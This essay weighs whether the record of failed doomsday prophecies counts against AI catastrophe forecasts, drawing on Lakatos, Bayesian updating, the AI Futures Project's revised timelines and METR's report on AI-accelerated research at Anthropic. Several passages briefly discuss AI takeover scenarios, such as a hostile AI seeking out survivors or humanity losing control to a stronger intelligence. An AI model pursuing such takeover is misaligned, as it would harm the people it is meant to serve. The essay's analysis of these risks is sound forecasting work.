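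Harold Camping suggested September 1994 as the date of doomsday, then settled on 21 May 2011. When that day passed, he said that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the world would end on 21 October. He based the new date on the same reading of the Bible and was just as sure of it. He changed his mind only the next year, when he admitted that he had been wrong to set dates. Not every disappointed group holds on that long. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes the classic account of a flying saucer group that supposedly grew more fervent after its prophecy failed in 1954. It reports that the group's leader recanted and the group dissolved.

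### Patches

Keeping a theory after a failed prediction isn't always a fault. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists routinely protect a theory's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. Astronomers did this when they proposed an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The adjustment was legitimate because it yielded a new prediction, the planet's position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of it.

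Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later tried the same explanation for a drift in Mercury's orbit. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and the drift was eventually explained by Einstein's theory of general relativity, which corrected a fault in Newton's theory of gravity.

Lakatos called a series of patches progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if each patch only accommodates what has already happened. Marxism was one of his examples of degeneration. Marxists had expected revolution in the most industrialised countries, and when it came in Russia they explained why, but he thought such explanations never led them to a successful new prediction. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of much the same thing.

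Setting a new date for a catastrophe also patches the theory that predicted it. The change is progressive only if the reasons for it imply something people can check before the new date. Lakatos gave no rule for when to abandon a degenerating theory, because such theories sometimes recover. His distinction between progressive and degenerating theories therefore works better on a long record of revisions than on a single one.

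### How much a forecast should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) present a numerical test for such records in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. People who learn by Bayes' rule must on average become more certain as their beliefs move. Someone who keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the present probability of an event and *p*′ the probability after the next piece of evidence. For a rational forecaster, as for the astronomers tracking 2024 YR4, the average of the possible values of *p*′ is *p*. Measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 10% and zero at certainty. Then

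$$E[(p'-p)^2] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[p'(1-p')]$$

where *E* means the average over what might happen. The expected squared change equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole series of forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%. The uncertainty is 0.09 and can't fall below zero, so the expected total of the squared changes is at most 0.09. If the forecast rises to 40%, falls to 10% and rises to 40% again, each change adds 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.27.

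That looks bad, but on its own it doesn't prove the forecaster irrational. A quantity that is never negative can be three times its average up to a third of the time, so a rational forecaster's estimates might swing this much because the evidence did. If the same forecaster averaged 0.27 over fifty unrelated questions that all started at 10%, luck would be a poor explanation.

People can also move too little. Someone who goes from 50% to 99% one percentage point at a time makes 49 changes whose squares add up to 0.0049, while the uncertainty falls by 0.24. Such a person could have predicted each step and should have taken most of them at once.

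The test does not measure whether a belief is true. Camping gave his date a probability of 100%, so his uncertainty was zero, his belief never moved, and he passed the test until 22 May. The test also requires the probability of a fixed event, for which a list of median dates is only a rough substitute.

### Eight years of AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has left an unusually full record of its revised forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022. Eli Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, when the group published *AI 2027*.

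AI Futures Project gives reasons for many of these changes. Lifland moved his forecast ten years earlier in 2022 because he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Some of his other reasons are weaker. He admits he doesn't fully remember why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people who expected AI sooner. Their expectations are weak evidence unless they knew something he didn't.

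Lifland changed his forecast five times between 2021 and April 2025, each time to an earlier date. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen, so he may have been reacting too slowly. Both men then reversed direction. The table gives their median dates after the reversal for human-level AI and for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

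| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Human-level AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Human-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Human-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
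| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's move in July 2025 had two causes. The project had corrected errors in its forecasting model, and METR had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. In December 2025 the project released a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because the project now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

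In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, and it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. Another way of averaging the results would have given 75% or 84%, but they thought it was a worse measure and used the lower figure. A later note raises the estimate to about 75% as of July.

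Their next forecasts moved earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the length of programming task AI can complete had been doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. They had already named this kind of evidence, since their model's main input was METR's measurements of task length. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of a person's work to one. He did so because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, and readers can't check that judgment the way they can check the doubling time.

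By August the authors had added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All the methods gave similar dates, but the authors were still very unsure. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland gives a 10% chance that an automated coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

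The largest change took less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The forecasters' biggest single reason for the change was a report that METR had published on 5 November.

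### METR's measurement

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That figure includes every cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without that help.

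Researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress, so it has to rise by more than 1.7 or 2 times to speed up progress by that factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour a doubling would take. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two or three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of two or three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally reported about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version.

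The evidence has serious limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders also can't see the researchers' reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real research.

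METR at least has little to gain from a dramatic answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations but no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic, which chose what to redact, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The timing has a rival explanation. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research, because AI was not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024, so their jump in late 2025 may have been the same one-off gain from the same kind of training, a year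 later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

The two explanations imply different results for 2027. After OpenAI's jump, its models improved at a new, steady rate. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly the present rate if its jump was of the same kind, and faster and faster if AI's help is compounding. A steady rate would not quite refute the second explanation, because AI could be helping more each month while the remaining ideas get harder. But a rate three or four times the old rate by late 2027 would be very hard to explain by the late arrival of reasoning models.

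### Updating or rescheduling?

The AI Futures Project has mostly updated its forecasts rather than rescheduled failed ones. It moved them to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, both times partly because of METR's findings. A prophet who reschedules has to choose a later date, because the old one has passed. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts while most of the dates were still ahead, and gave reasons that outsiders could often check. The amount of movement isn't suspicious either. By the project's reckoning, Kokotajlo gave about even odds of human-level AI by 2030 in late 2020 and again around the start of 2026. Suppose he gave 70% in between, when his median was 2027, and 90% after METR's report. His squared changes would total 0.24, while his uncertainty would have fallen by 0.16. That is some excess movement, but not much for one person on one question.

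The November change is harder to defend as proportionate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold boost from AI by November was under 4% even in the project's most aggressive forecast. A result that unexpected means that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Part of the new forecast came from keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's figures, which assumes those figures are correct.

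The chance that a report is mistaken can make a large difference to how far someone should update on it. Suppose one view of AI progress made a 1.7-fold boost 40% likely by November and another made it 4% likely. If METR could not be mistaken, its report of such a boost would favour the faster view by 10 to 1. Now suppose that, if there were no such boost, METR would still have a 20% chance of reporting one. The report would then be 52% likely on the faster view and about 23% likely on the slower one, a ratio of 2.2. Someone who began at even odds should move to 91% confidence in the faster view in the first case and 69% in the second. Lifland and colleagues did have other grounds, since several simpler extrapolations, including a stripped-down version of the model, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

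Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the error came earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he notes that six weeks before, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks what people had expected from a METR report from inside Anthropic. As with creeping certainty, anyone who could guess which way the report would change their view should have changed it already. But he also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

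The end of 2027 will be a better test of the group than anything so far. Suppose one of its forecasters gives a superhuman AI researcher a 65% chance of arriving by then, and a rival gives it 20%. If none arrives, the odds favoring the forecaster over the rival should fall by more than half. The forecast doesn't apply if there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, which is fair if the group says in advance what would count as one. A group that moved the year to 2029, blamed a minor delay and stayed just as confident would be rescheduling its prediction.

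### When it comes and how dangerous it is

All these revisions concern when AI will reach some level of ability. The argument for catastrophe also depends on a claim about what happens then, which a forecaster can leave unchanged for years while revising the dates every few months. The project's updates of April and August 2026 contain no probability of catastrophe. The November update says that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but METR's measurement of speed is hardly evidence for that.

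In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, made a strong update towards AI soon doing all of AI research, but only a moderate one towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. An intelligence explosion requires better AI to yield much more research labour, that labour to yield more research without waiting for computing power, and that research to yield better AI. Davidson found strong new evidence for the first step. He found less for the other two because, although a doubling shows that a shortage of computing power hasn't stopped progress yet, it could still do so later.

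METR also assessed speed and danger separately. On the day it reported the acceleration, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Good updating requires naming a threshold in advance, though people can still disagree about whether it has been reached. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" another of its thresholds, for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra, reading the same policy, thinks it already has.

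News about timing changes the risk over a fixed period. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. The risk by 2030 is 8%. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival by 2030 to 80%, that risk doubles to 16%. But if this person already thought that superintelligence was sure to come eventually, the risk over all time stays at 20%, unless an early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. That belief is reasonable, but it needs its own argument.

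### Four months of argument

The tournament that produced the medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI also tested whether discussion would change forecasters' minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters make forecasts, explain them to one another and revise them, and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

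The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group of people who were either worried about AI or sceptical. They still disagreed widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the worried group put at about 20% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. But the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the two groups seem to have disagreed more about how soon AI could do terrible harm than about whether it could.

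Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
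| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The combined factor is much lower than the product of the four, about 65, because the results aren't independent. AI improved faster than people expected, and that explains all of them.

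The experts tended to expect more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who did well on these short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly.

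### Sceptics

The superforecasters' misses should still change their estimate of the risk, unless they have a reason why not. Suppose a sceptic arrived at 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 19% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did. If several years of faster progress raise the first figure to 76%, the risk quadruples to about 1.5%, even though the sceptic's view of how dangerous superintelligence is hasn't changed. A sceptic who accepts the 76% but keeps the 0.38% must have lowered the 2% to 0.5%, and should be able to say what evidence led them to do so.

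Sceptics can also reschedule failed predictions. Someone who keeps postponing a predicted stall in AI progress is doing what Camping did, with the opposite conclusion. Sceptics can also patch their theory after a prediction fails. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 got this right within a year. A sceptic may fairly reply that the example was badly chosen and that such systems still understand the physical world poorly. By Lakatos's standard, that reply is progressive if the sceptic then correctly predicts other failures, but the theory is degenerating if the list of failures gets shorter every year and the sceptic remains just as confident.

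METR's early finding that AI slowed programmers down is a good test of even-handedness. Sceptics had reason to cite it in 2025. When METR collected new data, programmers from the original group appeared to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, plausibly between 38% faster and 9% slower. METR warned that the true gain could be larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment. Anyone who became more sceptical because of the first result should have become slightly less so after the second, but only slightly, since the range includes no gain at all.

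Some people who expected slower progress have changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who argued in 2025 that AI was further from replacing workers than its builders thought, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Sceptics who haven't changed theirs may be right to wait, given how much of METR's evidence is secret. They could name now what would change their minds, such as a speed-up at several companies, on tasks without clear answers, measured by outsiders who can publish their data. Those who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could say how much less confident they would be if the same measurements showed progress slowing.

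## The argument from failed prophecies to present risk estimates

Many people who reject warnings about AI see no need to follow the forecasters' revisions, or to examine the warnings at all. Prophets have always said that the world was about to end, they point out, and it is still here. Written out, the argument is:

1. Past predictions of doom have failed.
2. The estimate that AI could cause a catastrophe is a prediction of the same kind.
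3. The record of a kind of prediction carries over to its new members.

So the estimate is probably wrong.

Predictions differ in what would prove them wrong. Camping's was wrong once the day had passed quietly. Ord's 10% estimate would not be wrong if AI never caused a catastrophe, since he thinks it probably won't. The record of failed prophecies counts against his estimate only if it shows that the probability is well below 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is easier to challenge, because even a mixed record would be a reason to doubt it.

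### Coffee houses and trenches

According to the October 2025 essay *The doomers were right*, Yann LeCun once compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Seventeenth-century rulers worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Charles II tried to close those in England in 1675. The argument is that AI will turn out to be harmless, as coffee did.

Scott Alexander wrote in 2024 that he could not understand why intelligent people found this argument convincing. One failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. (He added that the rulers had a point, because people organising in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.) His most charitable reading was that the example was meant to remind people of many needless panics. But a critic who searches a hundred old warnings for a failure will find one even if ninety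 came true, so finding one is almost no evidence of how often warnings fail.

Alexander noticed his own side making the same kind of argument. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells this story to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander had liked the story, but then realized that it, too, is a single example of one person being wrong.

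*The doomers were right* argues that many of the old warnings came true and people stopped minding. For example, Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and few people now recite long poems. A reader objected that the essay picks its examples too, since people also predicted that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality and that the Rapture would come in September 2025. The reader said that anyone who wants to show that sceptics are wrong about the record has to collect unbiased data. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to the sceptics. A decline in reciting poetry is also far less serious than human extinction, so the essay's successes should be counted separately from Camping's failures.

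Some warnings of mass death have come true. In 1898 the Polish banker Jan Bloch wrote that modern rifles would drive armies into trenches, and that a great war would end in stalemate, hunger and revolution. Clair Patterson's warnings about lead were also right. Alexander also lists the Black Death, but hardly anyone had predicted it, so it shows that catastrophes happen without showing whether people who warn of them are reliable.

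In *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to the argument from failed prophecies, Will Petillo counts only warnings that many relevant experts supported, and comes up with four: famine from overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He counts the first as false and the others as real threats that cooperation has averted or reduced, and infers that expert-backed doomsday warnings are right more often than not. He admits that he was working from memory, and his list is incomplete. In 1976, for example, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. It's also doubtful that the ozone hole or climate change would have killed everyone, so most of the warnings Petillo counts as right were not correct predictions of extinction.

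His count depends on judging what would have happened without precautions, which can be hard. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits, and some people predicted that computers would fail disastrously at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. The same was true in countries that had spent much less, which suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But those countries often had fewer old computers and used software that others had already repaired. A sceptic could therefore reasonably count this as a failed prophecy, while a programmer could reasonably count it as a success.

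The claim that past predictions of doom have failed is therefore false if "doom" includes mass death. It is true of human extinction, but if a prediction of extinction had come true, no one would be alive to make the claim.

### A record that only survivors can read

Sceptics sometimes say that the base rate of human extinction is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the point but calls it "only mild comfort", since the past is a limited guide to the future. *Memetic Judo #1* gives survivorship as a more specific reason for caution, since nobody would be left to record a warning of extinction that came true.

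On 1,000 hypothetical planets, people hear ten well-founded warnings of extinction, each with a 10% chance of coming true. About 349 planets survive all ten. On another 1,000 planets, the ten warnings are nearly baseless, each with a 0.1% chance of coming true, and about 990 planets survive. Historians on every surviving planet in both groups find the same record of ten warnings and ten failures.

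Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. One view is that the record gives them no evidence about which group their planet belongs to, because they would have found the same record in either. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that an "anthropic shadow" hides past catastrophes of this size, and that people who estimate the risk from history will tend to underestimate it.

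The other view is that survival is itself evidence that the warnings were baseless. The group with baseless warnings has nearly three times as many survivors, so a historian who started with no idea which group was more likely should lean towards that one. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, because he would have been dead, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Teruji Thomas, another philosopher, has argued that the supposed bias from the anthropic shadow does not exist.

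Leslie's firing-squad example is persuasive for dangers that people have lived through. Someone who thought in 1960 that nuclear weapons would almost certainly kill everyone by 2000 should have become less confident by 2000, even though only a survivor could do so. The example applies less clearly to disasters that would have happened before people existed, because no one was then in the position of the person facing the firing squad. Most doomsday prophecies on record were made to living audiences, so their failures do provide some evidence.

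Survivorship bias cannot explain away most failed religious prophecies, because they predicted events that survivors would have noticed. Camping said that on 21 May there would be huge earthquakes and the saved would rise to heaven, leaving everybody else behind for five months. The Watch Tower Society expected the patriarchs to return in 1925. These failures show that calculating dates from scripture doesn't work, and we can learn this without knowing how often worlds end.

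People who warn about extinction for other reasons can be tested more fairly in the same way, by looking at their other predictions. For example, the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and also more accurate about its progress. People could live to see those progress predictions come true, but the predictions were about how fast AI would advance, not how dangerous it would be.

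### A god, a bomb and a Spanish fleet

The argument also works only if AI warnings are the same kind of claim as the failed prophecies. In *The AI messiah*, the political scientist Briggs (2022) asks readers to imagine a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people aren't ready, they will all die, or worse. If they have prepared, they will have heaven on Earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in making AI safe have this form. He gives such arguments a weight close to zero because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far.

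His readers offered other comparisons. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, in 10 years or 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province immediately. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats. All three reports sound wild, but they describe things that did change the world.

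These examples are better evidence that strange things arrive than that they destroy everyone. The atomic bomb came within three years, but it has not caused extinction. The conquest of Mexico killed an appalling number of people and ended the Aztec state, though more than a million people still speak the Aztecs' language. It is a good precedent for a society losing control of its future to a technologically stronger one, but a poor one for extinction. Readers also chose the three cases knowing how they had ended, just as LeCun knew how the coffee case had ended.

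Another reader rewrote Briggs's speech as a warning that greed and error are bringing climate disaster, perhaps in 200 years or perhaps in 20, but that we can live in harmony if we change our ways. The speech fits climate change almost as well, but nobody should judge climate science by that resemblance. A third reader imagined that anyone who learned the right rituals could pray to the approaching god and get real benefits, that companies were already making billions from prayer, and that the prayers worked better every year. In that case, people should take the man seriously. This is a good answer to doubts about whether powerful AI is coming, though it doesn't show that the AI will be dangerous.

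Briggs's class may also contain fewer independent failures than he supposes. One reply pointed out that most religions don't expect a messiah who will transform the world, and that a large share of the examples come from Christianity. A hundred failed dates for the Second Coming are all failures of one idea, so they are weaker evidence about new ideas than the failures of a hundred unrelated ideas would be.

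Briggs replied that he meant all claims that a god-like creature is coming and that people will flourish or perish depending on what they do before it arrives. He also said that he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of worrying about AI. Later he separated doubting messianic claims about AI from being complacent about it, which his post had conflated. He was as convinced as ever that the messianic claims were very likely wrong. But he didn't think that this justified complacency, because people from cultures steeped in Christianity or Judaism may use messianic language to express any great hope or fear. That concedes most of the argument from failed prophecies, since warnings about AI might then resemble prophecy because of the speakers' upbringing and not because of the danger.

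### Reference class tennis

*Multitudinous outside views* explains that good forecasters start from the rate of similar events, but there is no agreed way to decide which events are similar. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls disputes over this choice "reference class tennis". A critic had put belief in a coming AI transformation among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", with a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson put it among jumps in the rate of growth, of which he counted about four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he extrapolated an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, it would be the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which implies that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look silly.

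Some of these are classes of claims and others are classes of events, which causes part of the confusion. If a stranger says that your house is on fire, you might ask how often the stranger has been right or how often houses catch fire. Both questions are sensible, but they have different answers. Briggs counts claims, while the people who bring up Aztecs or farming count events, so both sides can argue at length and each think they have won.

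Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the most systematic attempt to count events. It collects reference classes for what superhuman AI might do, five of which yield a probability of human extinction within fifty years. The table gives his weighted average for each.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly intelligent or invasive one | Share of those species that died out | 6.7% |
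| Earlier inventions that might have looked threatening | Chance of extinction per invention, given none so far | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from a few incidents | 0.07% |
| Other known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and so on | 0.005% |

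The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, but the five averages do not all measure the same quantity. The product figure comes from things like recalled cars, withdrawn drugs and contaminated meat, and no recalled car has come close to causing human extinction. For existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from only a handful of deaths, and he calls the result tenuous.

The figure for species starts from the fact that about half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have driven no species to extinction. He therefore includes versions of the figure divided by the number of great ape species (eight), which reduces the 50% to 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (about 450), which reduces it to 0.11%. The extinctions that followed human arrival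 also took many thousands of years. He fits them into fifty years partly by measuring time in computation, assuming that a superhuman AI could do as much thinking in that period as humanity did over those thousands of years.

His class of inventions is the closest to the argument from failed prophecies. He listed past inventions for which he could imagine somebody at the time telling a story about extinction. He started with a neutral guess at the chance that such an invention would cause extinction, then lowered it because none had. His formula for the chance that the next one will is 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of past inventions. This gives 5% if he counts broad categories, of which his figures imply nine, and 0.6% if he counts individual inventions, of which there are about 81. The history is the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of how he groups the inventions,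 such as whether two kinds of explosive count as one failed prophecy or two.

The lowest figure comes from the class of known threats, which are mostly accidental. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably gives too low a number because a hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. He also notes that survivorship bias could make natural dangers look rarer than they are, though he doesn't think it much affects recent man-made ones.

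When Freitas-Groff combines all five classes, the result still depends heavily on how he averages them. The weighted arithmetic mean is about 3.8%, and the weighted geometric mean, which gives very small numbers much more influence, is about 0.03%. He nonetheless thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. People who are very worried probably have in mind what humans did to other animals, and the rest asteroids. Few of his classes support a chance of extinction above one half, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but most give estimates far above Briggs's "close to zero".

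### Balls from the same barrel

Past errors are sometimes a good guide to a new case. Yudkowsky gives the example of students who regularly predict that they will finish an essay ten days early and then finish it one day early. When a student who has done this three times says that the next essay will be different, a friend can safely ignore the reasons and predict that it will be finished one day early. This works because the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, the same causes are probably at work, and nobody picked the old cases to make a point.

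Camping's third date was the same kind of prediction as his first two. It is much less clear that an argument about training neural networks is. Yudkowsky thinks that in such cases people should stop arguing from analogies and reason about causes, expecting only weak and vague conclusions. Hanson, replying to him, denied that he had ever wanted to stop the discussion. In his view, reasoning about causes also depends on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and people should ask how well those have served others who relied on them. That demand is reasonable, especially when the abstractions are vague.

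How much weight the record deserves also depends on who is using it. Most people have heard many convincing arguments for false conclusions, and someone who can't tell the good arguments from the bad is right not to be moved much by another. For them, the record of similar-sounding claims may be the best evidence available. But the record matters less as the listener learns more, just as a person's habitual optimism is a reason to doubt their report of good weather only until you look outside.

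Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, describes experts who follow a rule instead of examining each case. A rule such as "that noise is just the wind" or "this technology won't change everything" is right nearly every time, so an expert who always follows it will have an excellent record. But that expert is no more useful than a stone with the rule written on it, because people employ experts to spot the exceptions. "The world won't end" is a rule like this. Its success so far doesn't show that anyone who applies it to AI has checked whether AI is an exception.

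The argument also draws on a few earlier warnings about AI itself. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and people who think the fear was silly now cite it against later warnings. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also by Alexander, compares this sort of reasoning to that of a patient testing an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

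The doctor made no failed predictions, because "this might be the dangerous dose" allows that the dose might be safe. If he had said each time that the dose would certainly kill, the patient would have been right to stop listening. The comparison assumes that some dose is lethal, which is true of drugs, but people dispute whether AI has an equivalent. It shows that a run of safe models is weak evidence against a cautious warning, but it can't show that a dangerous threshold exists.

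### "But AI is different"

Defenders of AI warnings usually try to separate them from failed prophecies by pointing to some difference. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, objects that this is too easy. When critics point out that people have controlled other people for millennia, the answer is that superintelligence is more capable and more alien. If they mention that present systems are short of computing power, they are told that a cleverer system would find a way round the shortage. No precedent can count against a system that is assumed to differ in whatever way the argument needs. The essay calls the premise "self-sealing" and blames it for the enormous spread in risk estimates among people who know the same facts.

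AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is an example of this pattern. It predicts that AI will start improving itself and become so capable that sceptics' calculations about what it can't do will be moot. The sceptics' evidence about today's limits would then no longer matter, and nobody can check in advance how capable AI would have to be for this to happen.

But the essay overstates how disconnected the premise is from evidence. One of its examples is that present systems show no recursive self-improvement, and METR's November report bears directly on that. People disagree about how much of the acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI, but they are now arguing about measurements. The claimed difference is therefore not self-sealing, because it can be measured.

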